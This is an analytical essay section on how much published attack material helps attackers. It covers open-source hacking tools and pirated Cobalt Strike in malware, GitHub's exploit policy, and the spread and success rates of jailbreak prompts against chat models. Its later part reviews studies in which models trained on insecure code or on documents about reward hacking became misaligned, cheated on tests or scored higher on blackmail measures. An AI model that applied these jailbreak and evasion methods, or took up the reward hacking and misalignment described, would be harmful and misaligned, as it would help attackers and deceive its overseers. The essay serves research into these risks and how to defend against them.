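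In *The OST map*, Litvak explains that he compiled leading open-source projects with many different settings to produce all the forms their machine code might take, then searched for those forms in a database of millions of malware samples. Security companies had already linked thousands of samples to particular groups, so a match could reveal that a group had built published code into its own software. The method works even when the group has deleted names and messages that would reveal the copying, because the code itself is harder to disguise.

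According to The Daily Swig's *Malware cartographers offer their insights* (2020), he checked 80 projects this way and added 29 script-based tools from other companies' reports. Those figures add up to 109. ZDNet's *Malware gangs love open source offensive hacking tools* (2020) gives a total of 129, and neither article explains the difference.

Litvak found that attackers at every level used these tools, from state-backed espionage groups to ordinary criminal gangs. They most often adopted remote access tools, which control a machine from a distance, and libraries for running code inside another program's memory. The most popular tool for moving through a network was Mimikatz, which extracts Windows login credentials.

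Attackers seldom used tools designed to steal stored passwords. Litvak attributed this to better products on criminal forums. They also seldom used tools that required real understanding to operate, even when those tools were clearly powerful.

The baseline for password stealers was high. Criminals could already buy better ones, so the free tools added little. Even the tools attackers did adopt may have given them little uplift, because Litvak measured adoption, and a group may copy a free library only to save a week's work. He told The Daily Swig that criminal groups have a strong motive to do this because they have fewer resources than governments. Saving time can still add to the harm if it lets a gang attack more victims.

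Skilled groups can also gain anonymity from public tools. Litvak said that the espionage group Turla had spent two years using Metasploit, the collection of ready-made attacks, for its first step into a network. If the attempt failed, defenders found only traces of a tool anyone might have used. The invented example in the first section showed experts gaining almost nothing from a write-up because it counted only their chance of success. A common tool can make an attacker much harder to identify even if it leaves that chance unchanged.

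Litvak recommended that developers make their tools more complex to deter attackers, or at least scatter unusual values through the code so that defenders can recognise it. The case for complexity is fairly weak. Attackers may leave complex tools unused because few of them need what the tools do, rather than because the tools are difficult. Complexity also deters the small security teams that the tools are meant to help, and it probably deters attackers less now than in 2020, since they can ask a language model to explain unfamiliar code.

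The advice on unusual values has a better basis. Mimikatz can forge a login ticket that lasts ten years by default, which is unusual enough for defenders to search for. But CERT-EU (2014), the computer emergency team for the EU's institutions, had already pointed out that ten years is only a default. Searching for that value therefore finds only attackers who don't change the setting.

### Cobalt Strike and the unlicensed copies

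The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says* traces Cobalt Strike back to 2012; the security company Fortra bought it in 2020. It is a commercial product, so its maker can choose its customers, but criminals get pirated copies from illegal marketplaces. According to Microsoft, the gang that attacked Ireland's health service in 2021 used one of these copies, took over more than 80% of the IT system and forced an organisation of over 100,000 people offline. Over two years, attackers used such copies to try to infect roughly 1.5 million devices.

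Some criminals didn't have to set the software up themselves. Recorded Future's *2021 Adversary Infrastructure Report* (2022) describes brokers who sold clients access to infected networks together with a ready-to-use Cobalt Strike server.

Recorded Future finds control servers by scanning the internet for their known characteristics. The table uses its figures, including its 2020 figure for the share of all control servers. The last column's entries for 2020 and 2021 are based on its counts for the ten most common testing tools of 2021, so they are slightly too high as shares of all testing tools.

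| Year | Cobalt Strike servers found | Share of all control servers | Share of testing-tool servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,441 | 13.5% | 39% |
| 2021 | 3,691 | 23.7% | 59% |
| 2024 | Not given | Not given | About two-thirds |
| 2025 | Not given | Not given | Just over half |

Detections doubled again in 2022, according to Recorded Future's *2022 Adversary Infrastructure Report* (2022). The company attributed this partly to better detection and partly to wider use. It can't tell how many of the servers belong to authorised testers, so the detections are not a count of criminals.

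In April 2023, Fortra, Microsoft and Health-ISAC, a body through which health organisations share information about threats, began a campaign against unlicensed copies of Cobalt Strike, according to SecurityWeek's *Cobalt Strike Abuse Dropped 80% in Two Years*. Microsoft had usually targeted the control network of one malware family at a time. This campaign aimed to remove the illegal copies themselves, wherever their users were hosting them, according to Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools*.

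Fortra's *Stopping Cybercriminals from Abusing Cobalt Strike* reports that after nearly two years, the number of unauthorised copies seen in the wild had fallen by 80% and the partners had seized more than 200 domains. The average time from detecting a server to taking it down had dropped to less than a week in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide. In July 2024, a police operation called MORPHEUS, led by Britain's National Crime Agency, reported 690 internet addresses to service providers in 27 countries, and 593 of them (86%) went offline.

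Fortra sells Cobalt Strike, so it benefits if people believe the tool's misuse is under control. It doesn't explain how it counts copies or give the starting number, and the takedown times cover only servers that somebody had detected.

Outside figures don't show a fall close to 80%. Recorded Future (2024) reported that Cobalt Strike was still the top control framework "by a wide margin" in 2023, and the company's *2024 Malicious Infrastructure Report* (2025) put Cobalt Strike's share of testing-tool servers at two-thirds in 2024. That share fell to just over half in 2025, which Recorded Future attributes to a slight decline in detections and to the larger number of tools it now tracks.

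The two accounts can be reconciled, but not easily. If half of all Cobalt Strike servers were unauthorised in early 2023 and licensed use then stayed level, an 80% cut in unauthorised copies would have reduced the total by 40%. Rapid improvements in scanning or growth in licensed use might have hidden a fall of that size. Otherwise, Fortra's figure is too high, or most of the servers were always legitimate.

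The security company Bridewell tracks servers independently. Its *2026 Cyber Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) puts Cobalt Strike at 38.4% of testing-tool servers in 2025, down from 42% in 2024. The report's counts of Cobalt Strike servers for 2025 are inconsistent. One chapter gives 3,944, which would be a fall of at least a third from 2024, and another gives over 6,000, which would be hardly any fall.

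Criminals might have moved to another tool. Sliver, a free alternative, rose from about 15% to 23.2% of the testing-tool servers in Bridewell's counts, and Bridewell concludes that attackers are using it more. But the number of Sliver servers rose only slightly, from about 2,250 (15% of the roughly 15,000 servers in the previous year's report) to 2,381 in 2025. If Bridewell counted in the same way in both years, most of the rise in Sliver's share seems to come from a fall in the total number of servers.

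The servers' locations may have limited the campaign. China hosted 42.3% of the Cobalt Strike servers that Bridewell tracked in 2025, but it isn't among the seven countries whose police Fortra credits with Operation MORPHEUS.

The campaign probably made pirated copies scarcer and shortened the life of many servers, but nobody has shown how many attacks it prevented. It depended on a licence that made the copies illegal. A similar campaign would have little legal basis against Metasploit, which came second in Recorded Future's ranking for 2025, because its open-source licence lets anyone copy it.

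### GitHub and the Exchange exploit

When a tool's licence lets everyone copy it, the website that hosts it, often GitHub, has the most control over access. On 2 March 2021 Microsoft, which owns GitHub, released fixes for flaws that attackers were already using in Exchange, its widely used email server. About a week later the Vietnamese researcher Nguyen Jang posted a proof-of-concept exploit on GitHub, which removed it within hours. GitHub acknowledged that such code has educational and research value, but said its rules did not allow an exploit for a newly disclosed flaw under active attack.

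Dave Kennedy, the founder of the security company TrustedSec, objected that Microsoft was removing a researcher's code aimed at its own product even though Microsoft had already issued a patch. Tavis Ormandy of Google's Project Zero argued that nobody can share tools with professionals without also sharing them with attackers, and that the benefits outweigh the risks. Marcus Hutchins, another security researcher, sided with GitHub. He pointed out that more than 50,000 Exchange servers were still unpatched, and that he had seen GitHub remove harmful code aimed at other companies' products too.

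Hutchins had the stronger point about uplift that week because so many servers were still unpatched. Kennedy's complaint was about who should decide, and it would stand even if the removal was right.

GitHub published draft rules for comment in April 2021 and adopted a revised policy in June. Under the policy, GitHub explicitly permits dual-use security research, including exploits, and assumes that people who post it mean well. It forbids using the platform in direct support of unlawful attacks that cause technical harm, for example by hosting components for malware to fetch. In rare cases of very widespread abuse, GitHub may restrict dual-use material to disrupt an ongoing attack delivered through its platform. It usually does this by requiring readers to log in, removing the material only as a last resort, and owners can appeal.

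Under the policy, GitHub also asks owners to describe any potentially harmful content in a disclaimer and to give a contact for complaints. The disclaimer can warn people who might otherwise run the code by accident, and the contact gives victims someone to write to, but neither makes the code harder to misuse. Restrictions depend on how attackers are using GitHub. Read strictly, the policy would not have covered Jang's exploit unless attackers were fetching it from the site during their attacks.

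### Whether defenders catch well-known tools more easily

Supporters of publication often reply that public tools, like the copied exploits Brian Gorenc described, are easier for defenders to recognise than private ones.

There is some evidence that attackers' reuse of known code and settings can help defenders detect them. Intezer searched for malware containing a known memory library and, in June 2020, found many samples of tools belonging to Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group. Tempest, a security company, examined over 6,800 Cobalt Strike servers and found that operators often left the default settings in place, which it notes can help defenders detect the servers. According to Recorded Future, about half of the Cobalt Strike servers that used a profile to disguise their traffic in 2025 used the same one.

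The Lazarus case also counts against the reply. Security products had missed almost all of those samples, although the library was public and anybody could have written a signature for it.

Actual detection rates are scarce, and the best available figures are for control servers. In 2021 Recorded Future found 3,691 Cobalt Strike servers by scanning. Researchers at BlackBerry, who also analysed the malware, counted about 6,000. Scanning therefore found at most 62% of the servers, and probably fewer, since BlackBerry will have missed some too.

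The same report has comparable numbers for QakBot, a criminal botnet that no one released for testing. Scanning found 516 QakBot servers, equal to about 16% of the roughly 3,200 addresses found by analysing the malware. By this measure, scanning found nearly four times as large a share of the public tool's servers. But this compares the tool with only one botnet, and Recorded Future attributes part of the gap to QakBot's network ports, which made it harder to scan for. Scanning also detects only known software, so it can't provide a rate for private tools that nobody has identified.

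Finding a server early has practical value. Recorded Future, which sells this information, says its scans detected servers an average of 35 days before other sources reported them in 2021, and 33 days before in 2022. A customer could block a server during that time. Blocking is harder when the tool turns up inside a company's own network, because it may belong to an authorised tester. Security software may recognise the tool without being able to determine whether to block it. Heppner's *How I learned to stop worrying and love ‘grey hat’ tools* explains that such software can't easily classify these programs as malicious.

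Makers of testing tools also have a commercial reason to make them hard to detect, since a red team whose software sets off every alarm can't test the client's other defences. Cobalt Strike lets users change the features that signatures match, which is why Recorded Future (2021) recommends several layers of detection. The developer of a rival product, Brute Ratel, used to build detection software and designed the tool to be hard for such software to detect. Somebody cracked it, and by 2022 the ransomware gang Black Basta was using it, according to Recorded Future.

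But not all attackers want the stealthiest tool. Brute Ratel made up only 3.1% of the testing-tool servers Bridewell counted in 2025. Recorded Future suggests that many attackers care more about blending in with other users than about avoiding detection, or have concluded that their targets won't notice even a well-known tool. Defenders had been able to study Cobalt Strike for more than a decade, yet Recorded Future lists the difficulty of detecting and removing it among the reasons it was popular in 2025.

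Even a large advantage in detection doesn't eliminate uplift. Let m be the share of attackers who leave a tool's recognisable features in place, and c the share of targets whose defences look for those features and stop the attack in time. If the two are independent, the chance of success with the tool falls from p₁ to:

p₁ × (1 − m × c)

Suppose m is 80% and c is 50%, so that detection stops 40% of attacks that would otherwise succeed. In the invented example from the first section, novices would then succeed 1.2% of the time instead of 2%, which is still twelve times their 0.1% chance without help. Intermediates would fall from 30% to 18%, against 10% without help. Experts would use their own tool because they would do worse with the public one. Total uplift would drop from 39.2 to about 19.

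To cancel the tool's advantage, detection would have to stop 95% of the novices' otherwise successful attacks and 67% of the intermediates'. The argument from detection is strongest for attackers who could have built something better but use the public tool anyway, and weakest for beginners, who would otherwise have had almost nothing.

A developer can raise m by putting the recognisable feature deep in the code, where removing it takes skill, and can raise c by publishing a signature on the same day as the tool. Both make more work for honest users, because a red team that wants to imitate a careful intruder will also have to remove the feature. A developer could give vetted customers a version without it, but the cracked copies of Cobalt Strike and Brute Ratel suggest that such a version would eventually reach criminals.

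## How jailbreak prompts spread and how long they keep working

Using a jailbreak prompt takes less skill than running a testing tool, since an attacker only has to paste text into a chat window. The author of a write-up has no separate code to leave out, so how much the prompt helps attackers depends heavily on how many people find it and how soon the model's provider blocks it.

### Prompt sharing in 2023

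The most detailed record of who shares jailbreak prompts comes from ChatGPT's first year. For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts of all kinds from 14 sources: Reddit forums, Discord servers, websites that collect prompts, and public datasets. People had posted the prompts between December 2022 and December 2023. The researchers counted 1,405 of them (9.3%) as jailbreaks, mostly because users had tagged them that way.

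Of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks, 632 did so only once. Another 28 kept refining and posting them for more than 100 days, averaging nine prompts each. The busiest account shared 36 prompts on three Discord servers over 250 days. These figures don't give the number of attackers, n in the uplift formula. Some people jailbreak models for fun, according to a PsyPost article on Nanna Inie's research, and many attackers presumably read jailbreaks without posting any.

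Shen and colleagues also found 131 "jailbreak communities", which are groups of similar prompts, not people. They counted the single-character edits needed to turn each prompt into every other, and linked pairs that were more than 50% similar. A standard clustering algorithm then picked out sets of prompts with many links to each other and few to the rest. A typical cluster would contain a prompt and edited versions of it. Prompts that used the same method but were worded differently would end up in different clusters, so 131 is not the number of distinct methods.

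About nine in ten clusters had fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small clusters appeared on two sources, came from two accounts and lasted 42 days, while the larger ones appeared on seven sources, came from 24 accounts and lasted 208 days. Shen and colleagues suggest that people pass on the prompts that work, but their tests give this limited support. On the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, prompts from the 11 largest clusters succeeded 69% of the time, compared with 64% for a sample from the other clusters.

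Until August 2023, at least 62% of the jailbreaks posted each month appeared on Reddit and Discord. From September, more than 75% appeared on prompt-collection websites, where visitors can search for prompts without joining a community. The large clusters usually began on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites an average of 23 days later.

One cluster of prompts took 109 days to spread from Discord to the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. Its users had tried to restrict access by asking one another not to post the prompts publicly, to avoid detection. They evidently believed that publication would make a prompt stop working sooner.

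The count of 1,405 probably overstates the supply of useful material. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) relabelled 2,674 distinct texts from the same collection and confirmed only about 900 as general-purpose jailbreaks, which a user can combine with any request. Many of the others were long role-playing stories meant to produce sexual content, which are of little use to someone planning a fraud. The totals of 1,405 and 900 aren't directly comparable, because the relabelling started with more texts than Shen and colleagues counted as jailbreaks.

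### How often the prompts worked

To measure success, Shen and colleagues chose five prompts from each of the 11 largest clusters. They combined each prompt with 390 questions, 30 from each of 13 areas that OpenAI's rules restricted, and ran each combination five times, for a total of 107,250 trials. An attempt succeeded only if the model answered the question, so a general description of the subject counted as a failure. They also asked the questions without any jailbreak as a baseline.

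They tested six models, all now long out of date. For GPT-3.5 they compared three versions, with these results:

| GPT-3.5 version | Direct question | Large clusters, average | Large clusters, best | Other clusters, average | Other clusters, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41% | 69% | 99.8% | 64% | 100% |
| June 2023 | 41% | 67% | 99.7% | 61% | 100% |
| November 2023 | 42% | 10% | 48% | 16% | 87% |

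The baseline is high because the restricted areas included subjects such as political lobbying, where the March model answered 97% of direct questions. Jailbreaks lowered the answer rate for lobbying to 90%, but raised it from 5% to 52% for illegal activity and from under 1% to 63% for fraud. The average gain of 28 percentage points therefore combines large gains on the most dangerous questions with small gains or losses on questions the model usually answered anyway.

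Five prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the earliest of them had been online for over 240 days. That figure measures how long the text was available, so the table is better evidence of how long prompts kept working. A prompt circulating in March 2023 would typically still have worked on the June version, which remained the latest available to developers until 6 November, so its useful life was about eight months.

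After that, most of the prompts made an answer less likely. With an average prompt, users got an answer 10% of the time, compared with 42% when they asked directly. The November model refused to do a simple sum when the request came with one of the failed prompts. Shen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard that recognised jailbreak attempts. When they altered the prompts, average success rose to between 27% and 39%, still below the rate for direct questions, but the best altered prompt reached 86%. Three unaltered prompts from the less popular clusters still worked more than 80% of the time.

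Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) got much lower success rates from forum prompts. For *Don't Listen To Me*, they collected 448 prompts and tested them on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2. Average success rates ranged from 20% to 29% depending on the type of prompt, even though they counted any response short of a refusal as a success. The two teams used different questions and selected prompts differently, which may explain much of the gap. Even so, the typical forum prompt was far less reliable than the famous ones.

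### What a shared prompt adds for an untrained user

The baselines so far are for people who ask once and give up. A real attacker who gets a refusal can try something else, so p₀, the chance of success without the write-up, should count successes with prompts people can invent themselves.

Yu and colleagues studied this with 92 volunteers, all of whom had used ChatGPT before. Half rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking at five or less out of ten, and the researchers classed them as novices and the rest as "experts". Everyone had to get GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story. They received an explanation of jailbreaking but no example prompts, and could make as many attempts as they liked. Half of each group could also use ChatGPT to help write their prompts.

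Of the 46 novices, 39 began by simply asking, which never worked, and 21 then tried minor changes, which also failed. Some never succeeded, but many found approaches that worked. Their ideas were more varied than those of the experts, most of whom imitated prompts already in circulation, but the experts did better overall. Help from ChatGPT made no statistically significant difference to the best result people achieved, though with 46 people in each group the study could have missed a moderate effect.

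These results give a rough estimate of how much a shared prompt helped a novice with an illegal request in March 2023. The model answered about 5% of such questions when asked directly and all of them with the best shared prompt, so the prompt raised the chance of an answer by about 95 percentage points for a novice who would otherwise have given up. If half of the novices who were refused would have found a working prompt themselves, the average gain falls to about 47 points, and if four in five would have, it falls to about 19.

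The figures of one half and four in five are assumptions. Yu and colleagues tested only the fake news task, and misinformation was the easiest of their six categories to obtain with existing prompts, so novices would probably have done worse with requests for help with serious crimes. The estimate also assumes that the novice picks the best prompt out of hundreds. With an average prompt, the gain would be much smaller and could disappear.

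Automation raises p₀ further. Yu and colleagues built a system that revised 766 of the volunteers' failed attempts without human help, and 729 of the revised versions worked. Anyone with such a system needs other people's prompts less.

All these figures measure only whether a model answers. To help a criminal, the answer must also be correct, usable and better than what a search engine or a ready-made script would provide.

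### Attackers and forums since 2024

Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025) provided the first detailed public evidence on state-backed attackers. It describes jailbreak attempts against Gemini as basic and based on publicly available prompts. Computer Weekly reports that Google had seen only a "handful" of these low-effort attempts. In one, a state-linked group pasted in public prompts and added coding requests. Gemini wrote simple conversion code and refused the next request. According to TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini*, government-backed groups from more than 20 countries had misused Gemini without finding any new techniques.

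This is direct evidence that attackers use shared prompts, and that the prompts gained them little on Gemini. But Google could count only the attempts it noticed on its own product, and it has a commercial interest in reporting that its safeguards held. In November 2025 Google also reported that attackers were lying about who they were to obtain restricted information. They didn't need a write-up to do this, so it counts toward p₀.

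*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) provides evidence on ordinary criminals. The researchers, who work with the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, searched its archive of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. They found 97,895 threads related to AI from November 2022 to December 2025, read about 3,200 of them closely, and later extended the study to July 2026.

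Forum users had early successes with jailbreaks, but after late 2024 many complained that working methods were increasingly hard to find and usually lasted a week or a few days. Nobody tested those prompts, so the lifespans rest on users' complaints, but they are much shorter than the eight months in 2023. In 2026 jailbreaking was still a major concern on the forums, and the methods were becoming more elaborate.

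*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025), by contrast, found that jailbreaks in real conversations were not much more complex than ordinary chats, even in specialist communities, and had not become more complex over time. The paper interprets this as a sign that users are not making progress while safeguards improve. Another possible explanation is that simple prompts still worked well enough for many purposes. The conversations also predate the elaborate methods that Hughes and colleagues saw in 2026.

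Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that jailbroken models helped beginners learn hacking or write working tools. Ready-made scripts already in circulation were more useful to most beginners. People who could already program found AI helpful, but mostly for generic coding that needs no jailbreak.

They also describe the market for "dark AI", chatbots that sellers advertise as having no restrictions. The apparent developers of one such product admitted that anyone could get the same or better results from ChatGPT with a well-known jailbreak. Google's February 2026 report describes a similar service called Xanthorox. Its seller advertised it as a custom, self-hosted AI, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* reports that it ran on other companies' models, some of them commercial. Such services package jailbreaking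 as a tool, and the customer pays somebody else to keep a prompt working. Hughes and colleagues cite a 2023 study of 212 jailbreaking services that depended on just eight underlying services, so a provider could disable many of them by blocking a few of those eight.

Much more worryingly, Anthropic (2026) concluded in its September threat report that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. It describes a hacktivist, several criminals and a state spy who each kept up campaigns against multiple victims, and says each campaign would have needed many skilled people a year earlier.

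Both accounts could be accurate. Anthropic reports selected cases from its own records, including attackers who never discuss their methods in public, while Hughes and colleagues studied what is common on forums anyone can join. Skilled or well-organised users may also keep a working method to themselves. The Anthropic cases are evidence that AI models can help attackers substantially, but they don't show how much a published jailbreak prompt helps. The hacktivist, for instance, got access with stolen keys.

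Other findings from security vendors are useful mainly as leads. BI.ZONE's *Threat Zone 2026* analysed more than 7,400 underground posts about AI and lists jailbreaking among the topics, but a count of posts doesn't measure use. Sophos found sellers offering access to AI models to customers who needed help with basic setup. Flashpoint reports that in the first half of 2026 attackers moved to running models on their own machines, where defenders can't see them. If so, forum posts and providers' records will both miss a growing share of misuse.

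### From forums to papers, or from papers to forums

In the documented cases, academics have mostly taken jailbreak prompts from the public rather than supplied them to criminals, as critics of jailbreak research worry they do. Shen, Yu, Piet and their respective colleagues all took their material from forums and prompt websites. Shen and colleagues add that researchers who generate jailbreaks automatically often start from prompts that people had already shared.

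No published study seems to have traced prompts from papers to forums. Shen and colleagues followed clusters of prompts from one platform to another, but their sources didn't include academic papers, so they couldn't have detected whether a prompt began in one. To find out, researchers would have to date each prompt's first appearance in papers, code repositories and forums, then look for close copies that appeared later.

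Some indirect evidence suggests that attackers in turn took little from research, at least from the more technical papers. Piet and colleagues left out machine-optimised attacks, a speciality of academic papers, partly because they considered such attacks less common, costly to use and dependent on expertise. Hughes and colleagues found no notable discussion of complex adversarial prompting on the crime forums. Neither finding rules out that attackers copied simpler prompts, or that people who don't post read the papers and used them privately.

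The direction matters for uplift because a prompt that is already on a popular website is part of p₀. Piet and colleagues defend printing harmful prompts by saying that they release the material solely for research and that the techniques are already public. Stating a research purpose changes nothing for an attacker who copies the prompt. But if the techniques are already public, that is a good reason to expect little uplift from reprinting the prompts.

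But researchers also add information about which prompts work when they test and sort what they collect. Shen and colleagues point out that finding the rare effective prompts among a large number takes a lot of time and labour. Yu and colleagues released their prompts together with the models' responses and human ratings, which would save both attackers and defenders some of that work. A ranked collection can therefore help attackers even if every prompt in it was already public, although the ranking goes out of date when the models change.

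### Hosted and downloaded models

A software maker can release a fix in a day and then wait months for administrators to install it. The provider of a hosted model, which users reach over the internet, can change the model or its filters for everybody at once.

Piet and colleagues tested how well a filter that checks prompts before they reach the model could keep up with new jailbreaks. A filter trained on one month of 2023 data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining it every week on prompts it had labelled itself kept the miss rate to about 0.3% over the ten months, while it wrongly flagged one harmless request in a thousand. Providers can update a filter like this much more often than the model.

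The method worked because popular jailbreaks changed slowly. The researchers also assumed that attackers weren't designing prompts to evade the filter, and they used votes on a website to partly simulate how prompts spread. They warn that the method would do poorly against a completely new kind of attack.

Posting a jailbreak prompt publicly lets more people use it but probably shortens how long it works, because it gives the provider an example to test and train against. A researcher who reports the prompt privately can shorten that time without spreading the prompt. Waiting to publish until the provider has responded is therefore especially worthwhile for hosted models, because a fix leaves no large group of users exposed unless the provider keeps older versions running.

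The difference can be measured in days of full exposure, the number of days an attack would have to work on every target to do the same total harm. For software with a repair half-life of H days, this is H/ln 2, or about 1.44 × H, assuming the write-up appears on the day of the fix, attackers try equally hard every day, and all systems eventually get repaired. For a prompt against a hosted model, it is the number of days from publication until the provider blocks the prompt.

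| Write-up | Days of full exposure |
|---|---|
| Software flaw in an emergency (half-life of 4 days, as with PHP2Shell) | 6 |
| Ordinary software flaw (half-life of 97 days) | 140 |
| Prompt for a hosted model, March 2023 | About 250 |
| Prompt for a hosted model after late 2024, by forum users' accounts | A few days to a week |
| Prompt for a downloaded model | No limit until people stop using the model |

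If the same number of attackers used a prompt each day, cutting the time it works from 250 days to seven would remove 97% of the total help it gives them. The real reduction is probably smaller, because altered versions can outlast the original and attackers may hurry to use a prompt they expect to fail soon.

Developers can release a safer version of a model, but they cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded, so people who keep an old copy can go on using the same jailbreak prompt. Hughes and colleagues saw forum users turn to established jailbreaks for downloaded models for this reason, and describe the models as "frozen in time". In exchange for that reliability, the users accepted slower, weaker models that needed expensive hardware. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards on hosted models hinder beginners, even though determined users get past them.

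A permanent jailbreak isn't necessarily valuable, however. Dolly, an open model in Shen and colleagues' tests, answered 86% of restricted questions when asked directly and 87% with a jailbreak. The prompts added almost nothing because the model had few safeguards to bypass. A jailbreak gives attackers lasting help only if the downloaded model is capable enough to be useful to them and protected enough to refuse direct requests. The best downloadable models are now only months behind the best hosted ones, so more of them may meet the first condition. If a researcher delays publishing a jailbreak for a model that meets both, the developer has time to protect the next version, but the copies people already have will stay vulnerable.

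## Language models as readers of attack write-ups

Attack write-ups also reach language models. AI developers collect text from the web to train them, and users paste write-ups into a chat or have a model look them up. Researchers can run experiments on models that nobody has run on human attackers, training copies of one model on nearly the same content with different framing and comparing the results. These experiments come close to the ideal test described in the first section, but most measure how a model behaves rather than how much an attacker gains from it.

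### Insecure code requested for teaching

Betley and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind in 2025, in *Emergent Misalignment*. They gave existing chat models extra training (fine-tuning) on about 6,000 exchanges in which a user asked for code and the assistant supplied code with a security hole, without mentioning the flaw. The models learned to write insecure code, but they also began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Some praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

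According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model. The misalignment rate was 20% on eight questions chosen afterwards because the answers were interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) that it was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

One control group was trained on the same insecure code, but the users' messages asked for insecure code and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class. The stated purpose kept these models from becoming broadly misaligned, but they still learned to write insecure code. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained on this version wrote insecure code at rates similar to those of models trained on the original.

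The experiment differs from adding a disclaimer to a write-up in two ways. First, insecure code contains a vulnerability that someone else could exploit, rather than an attack. Second, the new request did more than relabel the code, since the assistant gave faulty code to unsuspecting users in the original exchanges but gave users what they had asked for in the teaching version. Betley and colleagues suggested that the control group stayed well behaved because nothing in the teaching version implies that the assistant means harm.

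Tan and colleagues found that the purpose doesn't have to be a good one. They began each training example with a line describing the assistant as malicious, then removed the line when they tested the model. This almost eliminated emergent misalignment from three different datasets. On the insecure code, a line saying that the assistant's code often contains subtle errors also worked, but a similarly worded line that didn't mention errors did not. They explain this by proposing that a model changes less overall when the text already accounts for the bad behaviour. If so, a defensive label affects models only by offering one possible explanation of the content, and a vague label may not work.

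### Misalignment that returns with a cue

The teaching version looked safer in 2025 than it does now. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on it seven times and sampled 100 answers to each of eight questions. Almost none of the answers were misaligned when the questions had ordinary wording, but 7.1% were when the questions were reworded to resemble the teaching requests in the training data. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with either wording, so the rewording alone doesn't explain the result. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect (0.3%).

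The framing had therefore hidden some of the bad behaviour in GPT-4.1 rather than preventing it. The same kind of statement that had suppressed the behaviour also brought it back. Tan and colleagues saw this too, on a smaller scale, when they told models trained on the teaching version that the user was teaching a cybersecurity class.

In real training data, insecure code and attack write-ups are mixed with a lot of harmless text. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on such mixtures. In one, a fifth of the examples were insecure code and the rest were ordinary helpful chats. The resulting model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time in the standard test but 22% of the time when it had to format its answers like code, so a developer who ran only the standard test would have missed nearly all of the misalignment.

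Schreiber and Goldstein found emergent misalignment much less common than the early reports suggested. They reproduced it in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open models, twice each, on the insecure code. Only two of the 12, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned both times, and three more did so once. The other seven never did, so a defensive framing would have had nothing to prevent in them.

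Schreiber and Goldstein also tested the models at intervals during training. In the seven runs where misalignment appeared, the models had learned an average of 93% of the insecure-coding skill by the last test before it appeared. Stopping training early could therefore prevent most of the misalignment while keeping nearly all of the skill. This is good evidence that a model's inclinations and abilities can change separately, because the researchers separated them without altering the framing.

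### Documents about reward hacking

Reward hacking means gaming the way a task is scored instead of doing the task, for example by tampering with the tests meant to check a program. In January 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic investigated whether a model learns to reward hack from reading about it (*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*). They had a model write two large sets of documents, one claiming that Claude, Anthropic's model, always reward hacks when it can, and the other claiming that it never does. Both sets used the relevant vocabulary about equally often, and neither demonstrated a hack. Because the sets differed mainly in their claims about Claude, the experiment does not directly test approving against disapproving language.

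The claims changed behaviour in the expected direction in most of the models tested, though by only a few percentage points. In a small model called Haiku, reward hacking rose from 4.1% to 7.2% after training on documents that said Claude does it, and fell to 2.9% after training on documents that said it doesn't. Attempts to overwrite a program's tests were much rarer, at 0.09% after training on the first set of documents, 0.01% after training on the second, and 0.02% in a model trained on neither.

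Most of these effects faded when the team applied the kind of further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The increases in test overwriting disappeared, and the remaining effects were small. In a separate experiment, the team rewarded models for hacking, and all of them hacked more, including those trained on documents that described Claude as honest.

A forum post, *consider keeping your threat models private*, cited the study as a reason for caution about publishing descriptions of how AI systems might go wrong, since future models could learn to behave as described. Bostrom would call this risk a template hazard. The study is fairly weak support for such a broad conclusion, because Hu and colleagues used tens of millions of words on a single subject and put them all at the end of training, where they would have the most influence. They wrote that the results did not indicate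 an immediate safety concern.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested something much more like defensive framing. They trained Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, on about 56,000 documents they had generated, which presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and patch weaknesses. When questioned afterwards, the model spoke well of reward hacking and defended the idea in debate. The researchers then trained it on coding problems that it could pass only by cheating, to see whether the earlier training on favourable descriptions would keep the cheating from leading to worse behaviour.

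The effect was the opposite. The model that had read the documents learned to cheat sooner than one that had not, and it ended up more misaligned. On a combined measure that included blackmail and framing a colleague, its four runs scored 0.37 to 0.55, while five runs without the documents scored 0.25 to 0.36. The reported p-value of 0.008 is about as low as a comparison of four runs with five can give, so the direction of the effect is fairly secure, but its size is uncertain.

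Jose and Stastny think the model cheated sooner because the documents both described the hacks and presented them favourably. The experiment doesn't separate these two causes. An author who explains an attack to help defenders provides the same combination, and in this experiment the favourable presentation did not cancel the effect of the information.

Telling the model during the coding exercises that cheating was acceptable kept it from becoming broadly misaligned, even though it cheated just as much. Golechha and colleagues tried this on other models in 2026 and found no measurable benefit. Where the method does work, the statement has to accompany the training examples, and people who publish write-ups can't control what a developer puts next to their text.

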